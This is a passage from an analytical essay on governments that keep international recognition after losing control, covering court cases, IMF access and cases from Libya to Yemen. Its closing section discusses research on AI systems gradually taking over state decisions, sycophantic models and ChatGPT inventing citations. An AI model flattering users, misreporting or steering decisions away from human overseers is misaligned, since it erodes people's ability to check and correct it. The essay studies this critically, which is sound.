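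In the same year, Hobhouse refused to let Qalib collect the Somali rice money. Sawyer had the stronger claim on the facts, since his government was at least in the capital, but the American court did not decide the case on that basis. Field objects that so much deference to the executive lets it settle a lawsuit before anyone has argued it, and recommends the British approach. Libya's case suggests that the two approaches differ less than they seemed to in 1994, because English judges defer just as fully once ministers give them a clear answer.

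In older cases, American courts favoured recognition over control even more strongly. In 1923 an ambassador of Russia's Provisional Government could still sue on Russia's behalf in an American court, although the Bolsheviks had overthrown that government in 1917. The Soviet government, which ran the country, could not sue there until the United States recognised it in 1933.

Recognition also protects leaders from lawsuits. In 1994 a federal court in New York dismissed a claim that Jean-Bertrand Aristide, Haiti's exiled president, had ordered a killing. Aristide controlled nothing in Haiti at the time, but the United States still recognised him, so he had head-of-state immunity. Manuel Noriega had ruled Panama through its army, but the United States had never recognised him as the country's leader, and an American appeals court rejected his claim to immunity in 1997.

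American prosecutors later took the same line with Maduro. They indicted him while he was in power, on the view that he had no immunity because the United States did not recognise him as president (Hasar, 2025, *Recognition of Governments and the Prohibition of Intervention*). He now faces drug-trafficking charges in New York.

### Borrowing, signing and voting

The members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) decide which government it deals with. The IMF accepts a government when countries with more than half of the total votes recognise that government or deal with it in their own relations (IMF, 2026). The IMF paused its dealings with Venezuela in March 2019 over the question of recognition and resumed them in April 2026, and the World Bank (2026) followed the same day. The pause kept Venezuela from using IMF reserve assets worth about $5.1 billion. In July 2026 a Venezuelan deputy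 minister said that only $200 million of this had become available.

In August 2021 the IMF distributed new reserve assets among its members. President Hadi's recognised government could draw on Yemen's share, about $665 million, although the Houthis held the capital and the areas where most Yemenis live. Maduro and the Taliban, who took Kabul that month, had much more control over their countries but could not use Venezuela's and Afghanistan's shares.

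A country still owes a loan after the government that took it out has gone. Jackson and Rosberg cite an estimate that Zaire's governing elite misappropriated as much as 60 per cent of the national budget each year. When rebels overthrew Mobutu in 1997, the country owed foreign lenders more than $10 billion, and his successors inherited the debt.

The treaties such governments sign also remain binding. In April 2009 a minister in Somalia's transitional government, which held only part of Mogadishu, signed a memorandum with Kenya about the two countries' claims to the seabed. The Somali parliament rejected it a few months later, and Somalia argued before the International Court of Justice that it had never become binding. The court ruled in 2017 that the memorandum was a valid treaty that bound Somalia but did not prevent it from suing Kenya over the boundary.

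A government's votes in international bodies can also be worth money. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rises by an average of 59 per cent while it holds a temporary seat on the Security Council. Rwanda held such a seat in 1994, when its interim government was organising the genocide of the Tutsi and losing the country to a rebel army. That May its ambassador cast the only vote against an arms embargo on Rwanda.

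### Inviting foreign troops

The right to invite a foreign army may be the most valuable right a government has when it is losing a war. Lawyers disagree about whether a government keeps this right after it loses effective control.

Louise Doswald-Beck, an international lawyer, argued in *The Legal Validity of Military Intervention by Invitation of the Government* (1985) that there was serious doubt whether outsiders could legally help any government put down a widespread rebellion. If a government needs foreign soldiers to survive, its consent is poor evidence of what its people want. Under Pavlopoulos's rules, by contrast, a constitutional government could presumably still invite intervention.

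Hasar takes a position between these two, much like Barber's. Effective control normally decides who counts as the government, but recognition by the international community as a whole may make up for a lack of it.

Hasar also distinguishes what states may choose to give one another from what they must. No state has to exchange ambassadors with a regime, sign treaties with it or let it start lawsuits, so refusing these to an unrecognised government breaks no rule. But every state has a right to its property abroad, its embassy buildings and its immunity from foreign courts, and to decide whether foreign troops stay on its territory. A state that denies a country these rights because it does not recognise that country's rightful government is probably intervening unlawfully.

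Whether France could lawfully keep its troops in Niger in 2023 depends largely on the theory applied. Soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July and told French troops and the French ambassador to leave. France refused, saying they were there with the consent of the legitimate authorities, whom it still recognised. Hasar thinks this was probably unlawful. Under Pavlopoulos's rules France had the better argument, because Bazoum was the constitutional president and had not given up his claim. Hasar's exception for general recognition might also have helped France, since the African Union and many governments still treated Bazoum as president while the soldiers held him prisoner. In the end the junta's control of the country mattered more, and France announced in September that it would withdraw. Its last soldiers left before the end of the year.

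Letting an ousted president ask for foreign military help is dangerous because he has good reason to accept it on almost any terms, and the people who will live with the foreign army cannot stop him. Denying him that right is also dangerous, because plotters could then cut an elected government off from its allies by seizing the capital quickly. Hasar's exception reduces this second danger, but only when most other states agree about the overthrow.

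The same reasoning applies to the gold in London. Many European states recognised Guaidó mainly as a gesture of support and received his envoys as his personal representatives while Maduro's ambassadors kept their posts. Hasar sees nothing unlawful in that, but objects to Britain and the United States giving Guaidó control over Venezuelan assets while Maduro was running the country.

### Who can use the title

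None of these powers depends on whether officeholders make their own decisions. Christopher Clapham, a British scholar of African politics, called this "letter-box sovereignty" in *Africa and the International System* (1996). Outsiders address their letters to the presidential palace and treat whoever opens them as the state's representative, without necessarily knowing who decides the replies.

The political scientist William Reno showed in *Warlord Politics and African States* (1998) how rulers and foreign businesses could both profit from this arrangement. According to Reno, some rulers of weak states deliberately let their ministries and armies decay, because a capable official or general might become a rival, and relied on foreign companies instead. By 1995 rebels in Sierra Leone were close to the capital, and the military government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company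 that supplied soldiers, for about $35 million over 21 months. The company's soldiers drove the rebels from the main diamond fields, and a mining firm linked to Executive Outcomes received diamond concessions.

The government provided little of the force or management in this arrangement. It mainly contributed the signature that made the concession legal. A warlord could have sold the same diamonds but could not have given a mining company rights that banks, insurers and foreign courts would respect. But Reno also describes how Charles Taylor sold timber and rubber to foreign firms for years before anyone recognised him as president. Recognition makes such deals safer and attracts cautious buyers, but some buyers do without it.

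The philosopher Thomas Pogge gave these powers their usual names. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he defines the "international resource privilege" as a ruling group's power to sell a country's natural resources and give the buyer valid ownership. The "international borrowing privilege" is its power to take out loans that the country must repay. Pogge compares the ruling group with a gang that overpowers a warehouse's guards. The gang can sell the goods, but its buyers do not become their owners. When a group overpowers a government and sells the country's oil, however, other states treat the buyer as the owner and will protect the purchase.

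Pogge concludes that the two privileges reward people for seizing power and help them keep it by letting them pay for weapons and soldiers with the country's oil or credit. He suggests that new democracies could adopt a constitutional ban on repaying loans made to any future government that takes power illegally, which should make lenders more careful. Lenders and borrowers have shown little interest. A young democracy might have to pay more for its own loans if lenders took the ban as a warning of a coup. Refusing to buy a dictator's oil can also hurt the population, who lose whatever share of the money reaches them, and less scrupulous buyers may take the oil anyway.

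Most of Pogge's examples are rulers who control their countries. In a quasi-state, the recognised government still gets the privileges when other people hold the mines, but the privileges are worth less because it cannot deliver ore from a province it cannot enter. It can still license an offshore oilfield or borrow against future income.

Since January 2026, the Venezuelan government's title has served someone besides its holder. IntelliNews describes Rodríguez as governing under "de facto US tutelage". The US Treasury has managed the country's oil revenue since Maduro's capture and releases it to Caracas at Washington's discretion. IMF members holding a majority of the voting power still accepted her government in April. On this evidence, calling the government merely nominal would go too far, since it passes reforms and bargains with the opposition. But it has lost the final say over its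 main source of income, and the organisations that deal with it did not need to ask who controlled that income before accepting its signature.

### Why African states protected one another

Other states have often helped very weak governments keep these powers. Jackson and Rosberg offer four explanations for the survival of Africa's states. One is Pan-Africanism, the belief that all Africans shared a struggle against European rule. Independence was only practicable within the borders Europeans had drawn, so each colony acquired a right to exist as part of that struggle, however arbitrary its borders. Modibo Keita, the president of Mali, said that the colonial system had divided Africa but had also "permitted nations to be born".

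African governments also feared secession, because almost every country had groups that might want to leave it, and its neighbours could arm them. A government that respected its neighbours' borders could ask them to respect its own. Jackson and Rosberg compare this arrangement with Thomas Hobbes's argument that insecure people will accept a common authority for their own safety. When the Organisation of African Unity first met in 1963, Kenya's delegates said that Somalis who did not want to live in Kenya were free to leave, but the land would remain part of Kenya.

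The new states also joined a world that already had many international organisations. Membership of the United Nations or the Commonwealth confirmed that they existed, and their governments became skilled at using membership to get aid. Finally, outside powers seldom intervened without an invitation, and usually respected existing borders when they did. In 1977, after Somalia seized territory in Ethiopia, the Soviet Union switched its military support from Somalia to Ethiopia. Ethiopia then drove the Somali army out with Soviet and Cuban help but did not invade Somalia. Most exceptions came from governments that were already outcasts, such as South Africa's, although France restored a president in Gabon in 1964 and removed a ruler in the Central African Republic in 1979.

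Of the four, shared vulnerability explains the most, because it gave even hostile neighbours a reason to keep to the rule. Unlike Pan-African solidarity, it also fits how African governments behaved in the decades after independence. Several of them armed rebels in neighbouring countries, but hardly any recognised a breakaway state. Arming rebels harmed an enemy, while recognising a new border might encourage separatists at home. Tanzania, Gabon, Côte d'Ivoire and Zambia did break the rule in 1968, when they recognised Biafra during its attempt to leave Nigeria.

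### Wider reasons for keeping a title alive

States outside Africa have their own reasons, of which the norm against conquest is probably the most important for the survival of states. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, found in *State Death* (2007) that foreign powers often destroyed states by force before 1945 but have hardly ever done so since. The norm protects a collapsed state's land while the state legally exists, but it gives other states no reason to prefer any particular government there.

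Other states have a reason to keep the title alive because they need someone to deal with. A country's debts, airspace and citizens abroad still have to be dealt with when its government collapses, so other states look for a person who can sign for it. In the Libyan case, for example, Lord Justice Popplewell, who gave the Court of Appeal's judgment, noted that Britain had issued its letters recognising an authority partly to break the deadlock over the fund, so that it could work for all Libyans.

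Fear of precedent makes states cautious even when they accept the merits of a case. An African Union mission that visited Somaliland in 2005 considered its history unique and advised the Union not to regard recognition as opening a "Pandora's box". The Union did not act on the advice. Its members could not be sure that separatists elsewhere would see Somaliland as an exception.

Continuing to recognise a powerless government also takes little effort. An embassy can stay open or quietly close, and nobody has to explain a change of policy. Withdrawing recognition means choosing a date, a reason and perhaps a successor, and Britain's choice of Guaidó led to years of litigation. Leaving things alone mostly harms the people who live under the weak government, as Jackson and Rosberg acknowledged in 1982. Other states could send a government money but could not ensure that it spent the money properly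 without interfering in its affairs, so they helped to keep incompetent and corrupt governments in office. Jackson and Rosberg's main example was Zaire.

### What officials gain at home

Pierre Englebert, another political scientist, thinks that explanations of this kind focus too much on foreigners. *Africa: Unity, Sovereignty, and Sorrow* (2009) argues that recognition also gives local officials power over their fellow citizens, which Englebert calls "legal command". A Congolese official may go unpaid for months and have no working office, but his stamp and title let him stop a lorry, demand a permit and charge for it. An armed gang can take the driver's money too, but the official takes it in the name of the law, which is safer and easier to repeat.

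The official's authority comes from belonging to an internationally recognised state, even if that state works badly. Englebert uses this to explain why Africa has had surprisingly few serious separatist movements for a continent with such weak states and arbitrary borders. Local leaders who broke away would exchange a share in a recognised state for a place in an unrecognised one, and their stamps would lose much of their value. A Rwandan-backed rebel movement ran much of eastern Congo from 1998 to 2003 but never declared independence, and its leaders took posts in a national government when the war ended.

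This motive is hard to separate from realism, since rebels could also see that secession usually failed. But Englebert's account helps explain where separatism lasted. Eritrea, Somaliland and Western Sahara had each been separate colonies, so their leaders had some hope of winning recognition for themselves. South Sudan fits less well, because Britain had governed it as part of Sudan. If Englebert is right, foreign recognition creates supporters inside the country, because even officials who despise the president have a stake in preserving the title.

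### Proposals to withdraw or share sovereignty

Jeffrey Herbst, an American political scientist, proposed in *Responding to State Failure in Africa* (1996) that countries whose governments no longer controlled their territory should lose some of the privileges of sovereign states until they recovered. The United States already took a similar step when it "decertified" governments that failed to cooperate against the drug trade, reducing their aid and opposing loans to them. Herbst also argued that other states should be readier to recognise breakaway regions that governed themselves. Englebert went further in a 2010 newspaper article, calling on other countries to withdraw recognition from the worst-performing African states so that their rulers would have to look for support at home.

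Hardly anyone took up the idea of decertifying failed states. The United States withheld recognition from Somalia's governments until 2013, but it never treated this as a penalty that other failed states should expect. Someone would have had to decide which states had failed, and many members of the United Nations would have been voting on a rule that might one day apply to them. Aid agencies and creditors would also have lost the government they needed to deal with, just when the country was in most trouble.

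Venezuela provides some evidence on whether threatening to withdraw recognition would work. During seven years of non-recognition, the country lost the use of its gold and IMF reserves, but Maduro held on until American soldiers removed him. The comparison is imperfect because his government controlled the country and had powerful allies, including Russia and China. A weaker government might have given in sooner, or it might have collapsed and left nobody in charge.

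Krasner's *Sharing Sovereignty* (2004) proposed that weak governments keep their international recognition but sign agreements giving outsiders a permanent share of authority in particular institutions, such as a court or the office that handles oil revenue. Unlike a trusteeship imposed by foreigners, this arrangement would require the recognised government's consent. Krasner advised politicians to call such agreements "partnerships", since few leaders would want to tell voters that they were sharing sovereignty.

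Several governments tried this, usually when they badly needed money or help. Chad accepted controls on its oil revenue in return for World Bank support for a pipeline. It loosened the controls in 2006, and in 2008, after higher oil prices had made it richer, it repaid the Bank and ended the arrangement. For about five years from 2005, foreign experts had to countersign spending in important Liberian ministries and state companies. In 2007, Guatemala invited a United Nations-backed commission to help investigate corruption. The commission's work contributed to the fall of one president in 2015, and the next president ended its mandate in 2019 after it began to investigate him.

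Requiring consent made these agreements acceptable but also fragile. A government that still held the title could take back the powers it had shared, and tended to do so when the outsiders became inconvenient. The controls on Venezuela's oil revenue look similar on paper, with foreign accounts and, for the gold, international auditors. But the United States took over the revenue after capturing the country's president, and it is much less clear that Caracas could end the arrangement as Chad did.

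## How recognition without control comes to an end

Recognition without control can end when other states recognize whoever runs the country instead, or when foreign soldiers return the country to the recognized government's control. Both have happened to governments that lost their capitals since 1979, but Yemen's government has gone more than twelve years without either.

| Government | Territory it kept after losing the capital | How long it kept the title | Main backers | What closed the gap |
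|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaddafi's, in Libya | Sirte, Bani Walid and parts of the south | About three weeks at the United Nations, to 16 September 2011 | A few African and Latin American governments | The rebel council took the seat |
| Democratic Kampuchea and its successor coalition, in Cambodia | Camps and strips of land near the Thai border | More than eleven years, from January 1979 | China, the United States and Cambodia's non-communist neighbours | Its backers turned to a joint council in 1990 |
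| Rabbani's, in Afghanistan | About a third of the country in 1997, perhaps a tenth by 2001 | Five years, from September 1996 | Russia, Iran and India | An interim administration took over in December 2001 |
| Aristide's, in Haiti | None | Three years, from September 1991 | The United States and most of the Americas | American troops landed and he returned |
| Kabbah's, in Sierra Leone | Almost none | Over nine months, from May 1997 | Nigeria, Britain and the Organisation of African Unity | A Nigerian-led force retook the capital |
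| Yemen's | Aden and parts of the south and east | Since September 2014 | Saudi Arabia and almost every other state | Nothing yet |

### Libya in 2011

Muammar Gaddafi lost most of eastern Libya in February 2011, and the rebels there founded the National Transitional Council. He still held Tripoli and most of the west, so he remained the government under the capital-city test. Italy nevertheless recognised the council on 4 April, and France and the United States followed over the next three months. Landau-Wells cites evidence that Italy and France were also trying to secure good treatment for their oil companies after the war.

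On 16 May the British foreign secretary, William Hague, repeated that Britain recognised states, not governments, and said the council could open an office in London but not an embassy. Gaddafi's staff still ran the Libyan embassy there, although a mob had destroyed the British embassy in Tripoli and Britain had expelled his ambassador. In July Britain dropped its policy and recognised the council as the government of Libya, though the council had little authority outside the east. Warbrick (2012), in *British Policy and the National Transitional Council of Libya*, concludes that other states supported the council "to secure its effective control in Libya, not because of it".

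In Libya, early recognition of the council helped it take control, which would normally have been the grounds for recognising it. States that recognised the council gave it billions of dollars in frozen Libyan assets during the war.

Most states waited until the battle for Tripoli to recognise Libya's National Transitional Council. Thirty countries recognised it between 20 August 2011, as the assault on the city began, and 31 August, when the rebels declared that they controlled the city. Russia, which had objected to NATO's part in the war, recognised the council on 1 September, and China did so on 12 September. The council received Libya's seat at the United Nations on 16 September, although twelve states protested. Gaddafi was still at large, and his forces went on fighting until his death on 20 October.

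The council never controlled all of Libya. Warbrick notes that the groups that did most to overthrow Gaddafi came from the west and south-west and had no formal link to the original uprising. The country later split between two governments, and Chalvantzis (2021) argues in *Recent Practice in Recognition of Governments* that by November 2020 neither was conclusively the lawful one.

### Cambodia's capital falls twice

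Cambodia's capital, Phnom Penh, changed hands in 1975 and again in 1979, with opposite effects on recognition. Before 1975 the government of Lon Nol, who had taken power in a coup, held the capital and several other cities. Prince Sihanouk, whom Lon Nol had overthrown, was allied with the communist Khmer Rouge. In 1973 Sihanouk told the UN General Assembly that their forces controlled 80 per cent of the territory and 90 per cent of the population, but the Assembly left Cambodia's seat with Lon Nol's government.

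Cambodia's government lost its international recognition within weeks once the capital was about to fall. The Soviet Union recognised the Khmer Rouge rebels on 30 March 1975, and France did so on 12 April. The rebels took the city on 17 April, and China, Canada and Britain had all recognised them by 2 May. Their delegate took Cambodia's seat at the United Nations that October without debate.

Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge out of Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. The next day Heng Samrin, the Cambodian leader Vietnam had installed, told the Security Council that his side now controlled the whole country. He objected that hearing a delegate of Pol Pot's "non-existent government" would interfere in Cambodia's affairs. But Pol Pot's government, which called the country Democratic Kampuchea, kept Cambodia's UN seat. The General Assembly accepted its credentials that September by 71 votes to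 35.

Democratic Kampuchea's supporters compared it to the governments that fled Nazi occupation. Talmon quotes the Chinese and Singaporean delegates, who reminded the General Assembly in 1982 that other states had recognised those governments even though they controlled nothing at home. The comparison was sound in that Vietnam had invaded Cambodia, but none of the wartime governments had killed a large part of its own population.

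In June 1982 the Khmer Rouge government was in danger of losing Cambodia's UN seat, so it formed a coalition with Sihanouk and Son Sann, a former prime minister. Sihanouk became the coalition's president, while the Khmer Rouge kept the strongest army. The coalition kept the seat in October, when the General Assembly rejected a challenge to its credentials by 90 votes to 29.

Vietnam's withdrawal in September 1989 removed the coalition's best argument for holding Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. The following year the United States and the twelve members of the European Community stopped supporting the coalition's claim. They said it had been reasonable to seat the coalition while it was fighting a Vietnamese army, but the war had become a civil war in which the United Nations should not take sides.

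According to Talmon, no state switched its recognition to the government in Phnom Penh, even though it ran most of Cambodia and no longer had Vietnamese troops to protect it. In September 1990 the two sides agreed to form a Supreme National Council of twelve members, and the Security Council accepted it as Cambodia's only legitimate authority for the transition. The members could not agree on who should lead it, so Cambodia's UN seat stayed empty that autumn. The Supreme National Council took the seat in 1991.

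### Rabbani regains Kabul and loses the presidency

The Taliban captured Kabul in September 1996 from President Burhanuddin Rabbani, who had stayed in office past the term the Afghan factions had agreed on. His forces retreated north and kept fighting. Even Pakistan, the Taliban's main supporter, took about eight months to recognise them. It then asked the United Nations to give them Afghanistan's seat, arguing that they held Kabul and almost two-thirds of the country. The other members ignored this argument, although Landau-Wells points out that other rebels had won recognition with as much control.

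No legal rule clearly explains the refusal to give the Taliban Afghanistan's UN seat. The Taliban had a great deal of Pakistani help, but they were an Afghan movement that was winning a civil war, and Rabbani had no strong constitutional claim. His delegates kept the seat mainly because so few governments wanted the Taliban to have it. Other states objected to how the Taliban treated women and, increasingly, to their sheltering of Osama bin Laden. Russia, Iran and India armed or financed Rabbani's side because they feared what the Taliban might do outside Afghanistan.

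Rabbani had kept the title of president of Afghanistan for five years without controlling the capital. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American bombing and his allies on the ground broke the Taliban's hold on the country. The Taliban abandoned Kabul in November, and Rabbani moved back into the presidential palace. Within weeks, Afghan factions meeting near Bonn under United Nations auspices chose Hamid Karzai, whom other states preferred to Rabbani, to lead an interim administration. Rabbani gave way to him on 22 December, about five weeks after returning to Kabul.

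### Two presidents who returned

Haiti's army deposed President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in September 1991, less than eight months after his inauguration. The members of the Organization of American States refused to recognise the governments the army installed, but neither this nor sanctions nor a 1993 deal with the generals brought him back. In July 1994 the Security Council authorised the use of force. American troops landed in September, after the generals had agreed to leave, and Aristide returned on 15 October.

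President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah of Sierra Leone fled to Guinea after a coup in May 1997. No state recognised the junta. A West African force, mostly Nigerian, drove it out of the capital, Freetown, in February 1998, and Kabbah returned in March. His control remained fragile, and rebels fought their way back into Freetown in January 1999. The war did not end until 2002.

Other states stood by the elected presidents in these two cases, but they did not always do so in the 1990s. President Pascal Lissouba of Congo-Brazzaville had also won an election, but in October 1997 Denis Sassou-Nguesso overthrew him with the help of about 3,500 Angolan soldiers. Other governments deplored this but recognised Sassou-Nguesso soon after his inauguration on 25 October.

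Kabbah and Lissouba lost their capitals to armed opponents within five months of each other. The most obvious difference is that Nigeria already had troops in Sierra Leone and was willing to fight for Kabbah, whereas the most important foreign army in Congo sided with Lissouba's opponents. In Burundi, the Organisation of African Unity and several governments formally continued to recognise President Sylvestre Ntibantunganya after a coup in July 1996, but nobody sent an army to restore him and he never returned to the presidency.

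### Yemen at the end of 2026

In 2022, Hadi handed leadership of Yemen's recognized government to the Presidential Leadership Council, but the Houthis still hold the capital, Sanaa. The government has been based mainly in the southern port of Aden since 2015.

The position of Yemen's recognized government worsened sharply in 2026. Khabar Agency's *Yemen's Government Faces Popular Trust Crisis Despite International Recognition* (2026), a Yemeni report from June, described an unprecedented loss of public trust in the areas the government still controlled. In September the Houthis overran the coast near Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the mouth of the Red Sea. The Jerusalem Post's *UN emergency session addresses Houthi advances, Saudi border attacks* reported that the government used its standing at the United Nations to ask the Security Council for help.

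A counteroffensive in October failed. By early November the two sides were fighting about 80 kilometres from Aden (Xinhua, *Yemen's PLC chief reshuffles cabinet amid battlefield pressure*, 2026). On 15 November government forces announced that they were leaving the strait to defend Aden. *Yemeni government force retreats from strait in major setback* (Ghobari, 2026) called this retreat the apparent end of the campaign. On 2 December the UN envoy, Hans Grundberg, told the Security Council that the Houthis were tightening their hold around the city of Taiz and expanding towards the Gulf of Aden. *Yemen enters dangerous downward spiral* (Xinhua, 2026) also quotes him as saying that September had been the deadliest month in over a decade.

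Apart from Iran, which exchanged ambassadors with the Houthis years ago, hardly any state has treated them as Yemen's government. The changes under discussion would leave recognition with the Houthis' opponents. Dominican Republic Post's *Military setbacks cloud future of Yemen's Presidential Leadership Council* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera report, lists proposals for a smaller council or a president with two deputies. Yazeed al-Jeddawy, a Yemeni researcher interviewed for the report, said that any such change would need agreement among the main Yemeni factions and that Saudi Arabia's position would be particularly important. The Houthis have also approached Saudi Arabia through Oman, to which they said in late November they had sent a peace proposal so that it could mediate.

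### Control, rivals and powerful states

Loss of control is the weakest explanation for why recognition ends. Pol Pot's government kept its recognition after losing control in 1979, as did Aristide's in 1991 and Yemen's about a decade ago. Lon Nol's government did lose recognition when it fell, and states rushed to recognise Libya's council as Tripoli fell, but in both cases a rival was ready to take over. Loss of control is not strictly necessary either, since Italy, France, the United States and Britain all stopped recognising Gaddafi's government while he still held his capital.

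All six cases in the table fit the explanation that recognition ends when there is a rival that other states will accept. Libya had such a rival. Cambodia and Afghanistan had none until negotiators created one, and recognition of the old governments then ended quickly. Haiti's generals and Sierra Leone's junta never became acceptable to other states, and the Houthis have not so far.

This perfect fit is somewhat suspect, because it is easy to call a rival acceptable once other states have accepted it. The explanation is useful only if one can tell beforehand which rivals they will accept. A regime usually has trouble gaining acceptance if a foreign army installed it or, since the early 1990s, if it overthrew an elected president. But Sassou-Nguesso overthrew an elected president with a foreign army's help, and other states accepted him almost at once.

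The preferences of powerful states help explain cases like Lissouba's, since no outside power was prepared to fight for him. They also help explain when recognition ends. Georgia's government fled to Paris after the Red Army invaded in 1921, and France let it keep a legation there for more than a decade, although the Soviet government that replaced it was firmly in control. In 1932 France signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in which each side promised not to support groups claiming to be the other's government. Talmon recounts that such agreements led to the closure of the exiles' missions.

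Powerful states often disagree about which government to recognize, and they do not always get their way. The Soviet Union backed Heng Samrin's government in Cambodia throughout the 1980s but could not get it seated at the UN. China's Nationalist government lost the mainland in 1949 and kept the country's UN seat for 22 years, a delay that Landau-Wells attributes mainly to the United States. American support was no longer sufficient once enough other members preferred the government in Beijing, and in October 1971 the General Assembly gave Beijing the seat by 76 votes to 35, with the United States voting against.

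A few selected cases cannot show which explanation is right. Most of these governments are well known because they kept their titles long after losing their capitals, but quick changes of recognition are more common. In the civil wars that Landau-Wells did not study in detail, foreign allies that recognised rebels before the fighting ended typically did so about two days after the rebels took the capital. The explanations also overlap, because powerful states have a large say in which rivals other states will accept.

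The comparison suggests that governments seldom lose recognition just because they lose control. Usually a replacement must also be available. If the Houthis captured Aden, Yemen's government would therefore probably remain the recognized one, perhaps based in Riyadh, until other states recognized the Houthis or a settlement produced a new government.

### Titles that ended without a successor

Recognition usually passes to a successor government, but not always. Somalia lost its government in 1991 without gaining another. In 1981 Australia followed Britain in withdrawing recognition from Pol Pot's government, and neither country recognised a successor. Most other states apparently thought any government was better than none.

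Recognition can also end when the recognised leader's term of office expires. When Delvalle's term as president of Panama expired, the United States recognised nobody in his place for more than three months. But it had been almost alone in recognising Delvalle after his overthrow, so few other states had to decide whether to recognise a successor.

Montenegro's government ended because the state itself disappeared. King Nicholas fled an Austro-Hungarian invasion during the First World War. When the war ended, Serbian troops occupied the country, and an assembly they controlled deposed him and voted for union with Serbia. The Allies promised Montenegrins a free choice, then treated their participation in the Yugoslav elections of November 1920 as that choice and withdrew recognition from the king's government. No other government of Montenegro replaced it, although the new Yugoslav state took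 over the territory.

Wartime France is the closest example of a nominal government losing recognition. The United States stopped recognising Vichy in November 1942 but did not recognise Charles de Gaulle's movement in its place. Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, explained in July 1943 that no French group could claim to represent people living under occupation, so the United States would recognise none until France was free. It recognised no French government until October 1944, almost two years after it dropped Vichy. The United States had other reasons to drop Vichy, whose troops had just fired on American soldiers in North Africa. It could also wait to recognise a successor because it was already working with French officers and officials there.

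## How AI systems could come to decide while a human government stays in office

Vichy's ministers lost the power to decide because of a foreign army. Some researchers think a government could also lose that power without an invasion, a coup or any breach of its constitution. Ministers would still sign laws and budgets, but AI systems would decide what was in them. Most of these accounts concern language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can summarise documents, draft replies and carry out tasks. Nobody has shown that any government has reached this point.

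### What a state needs from its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because people can vote, but largely because no state can run without them. Even a dictator needs people to staff offices and carry weapons, which gives the population some leverage. If AI systems did this work, that leverage would shrink.

| What the state needs | How this restrains it today | How AI could weaken the restraint |
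|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A government that taxes earnings gains from keeping people educated and productive | It could live on taxes on AI profits |
| Workers | The need for skilled workers has encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights | AI systems could do much of the work |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, or stand aside while a government falls | Autonomous weapons could replace them, and AI surveillance could detect unrest before it spread |
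| Officials and judges | They apply the law with some discretion and can object to an order | AI systems could process cases, draft laws and interpret them |

AI systems could come to make a government's decisions without anyone planning it. States will want the most capable armies and economies if they fear their rivals. Automated offices may be cheaper and faster, and rulers may welcome AI officials that don't take bribes or build their own following. Each replacement of a person with an AI system can be sensible by itself. People as a whole might lose influence even if every AI system does exactly what its users ask.

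Kulveit and colleagues' closest historical comparison is the rentier state, whose government lives on income such as oil revenue and taxes its citizens lightly. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and it tends to be less answerable to everyone else. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money also failed to keep the Shah of Iran in power. The last government he appointed fell in February 1979, after the army declared itself neutral. Even rich governments have needed soldiers, so automating the army and the police would probably matter more than automating the work that produces tax revenue.

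The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people might live well, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. Voters would have less and less effect on the result. Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer secure basic freedoms, or perhaps even food and shelter. The state might pursue its own survival, govern by rules that no human could follow and treat human involvement as a security risk. A nominal government could exist in either condition, but it would be harder to notice under relative disempowerment because little would seem to have gone wrong.

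This account explains why a state might stop serving its citizens, but it is less clear on why its rulers would lose control. A president with an automated army and a steady income from AI companies would need the population less, and would be more powerful than before if the machines obeyed. Kulveit and colleagues answer that government by AI would become too complicated for officials to review, and that any review would depend on still more AI. They do not estimate how far this process has gone in any country, and they call for ways to measure it.

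### The ruler who only signs

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) uses examples from imperial China to distinguish *auctoritas*, the formal right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern. An emperor could not see conditions across the empire or read every report, so he relied on intermediaries. He could in principle reject anything they sent him, but checking it took so much effort that he usually accepted it. An intermediary could therefore govern without claiming the throne.

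Niu's earliest example comes from the Qin dynasty. In 207 BC the chief minister, Zhao Gao, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what they saw. Some kept silent and some agreed that it was a horse. Zhao Gao later prosecuted the ones who had said it was a deer. The officials learned that they could be punished for contradicting Zhao Gao, and after that the emperor could not count on them to tell him the truth.

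Niu compares this with a common way of training language models, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that get high ratings. These models sometimes agree with a user's mistaken opinion, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao frightened officials to serve his own plans, whereas a sycophantic model tells users what they already believe. A minister flattered by a model may be badly informed, but still makes the decision based on his or her own opinions.

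After the An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to send military orders faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs' office gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If he learned of a famine only after approving a campaign, it could not affect his decision, even though nobody had forged a report. Many AI systems make a similar selection when they search a collection of documents. The software scores each document by how closely it resembles the question and passes on only the top few, so the user never sees the rest.

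The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to rule alone, and the paperwork then became too much for one person. Secretaries began drafting a reply to each document on a slip attached to it. The emperor could approve the draft with a few strokes of red ink, but to reject it he had to work out another reply from the beginning. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

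A fluent draft by a language model also tempts people to accept it without checking. In 2023 an American lawyer filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer could have caught the mistake by looking them up, as the other side's lawyers did. Ministers do not always have an opponent who checks their documents this carefully.

Some of the Chinese cases support the argument better than others. Zhao Gao drove the emperor to suicide soon after the episode with the deer, and the Tang eunuchs commanded palace troops and installed and removed emperors, so both also relied on force. The Ming secretaries had no army, which makes them the best parallel for software that drafts replies. But Ming emperors could still overrule or remove them. In 1548 the Jiajing emperor ordered the execution of Xia Yan, who had until recently been his senior secretary. An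 emperor who usually signs what he receives still has control if he can refuse and have his own decision carried out.

### Robodebt

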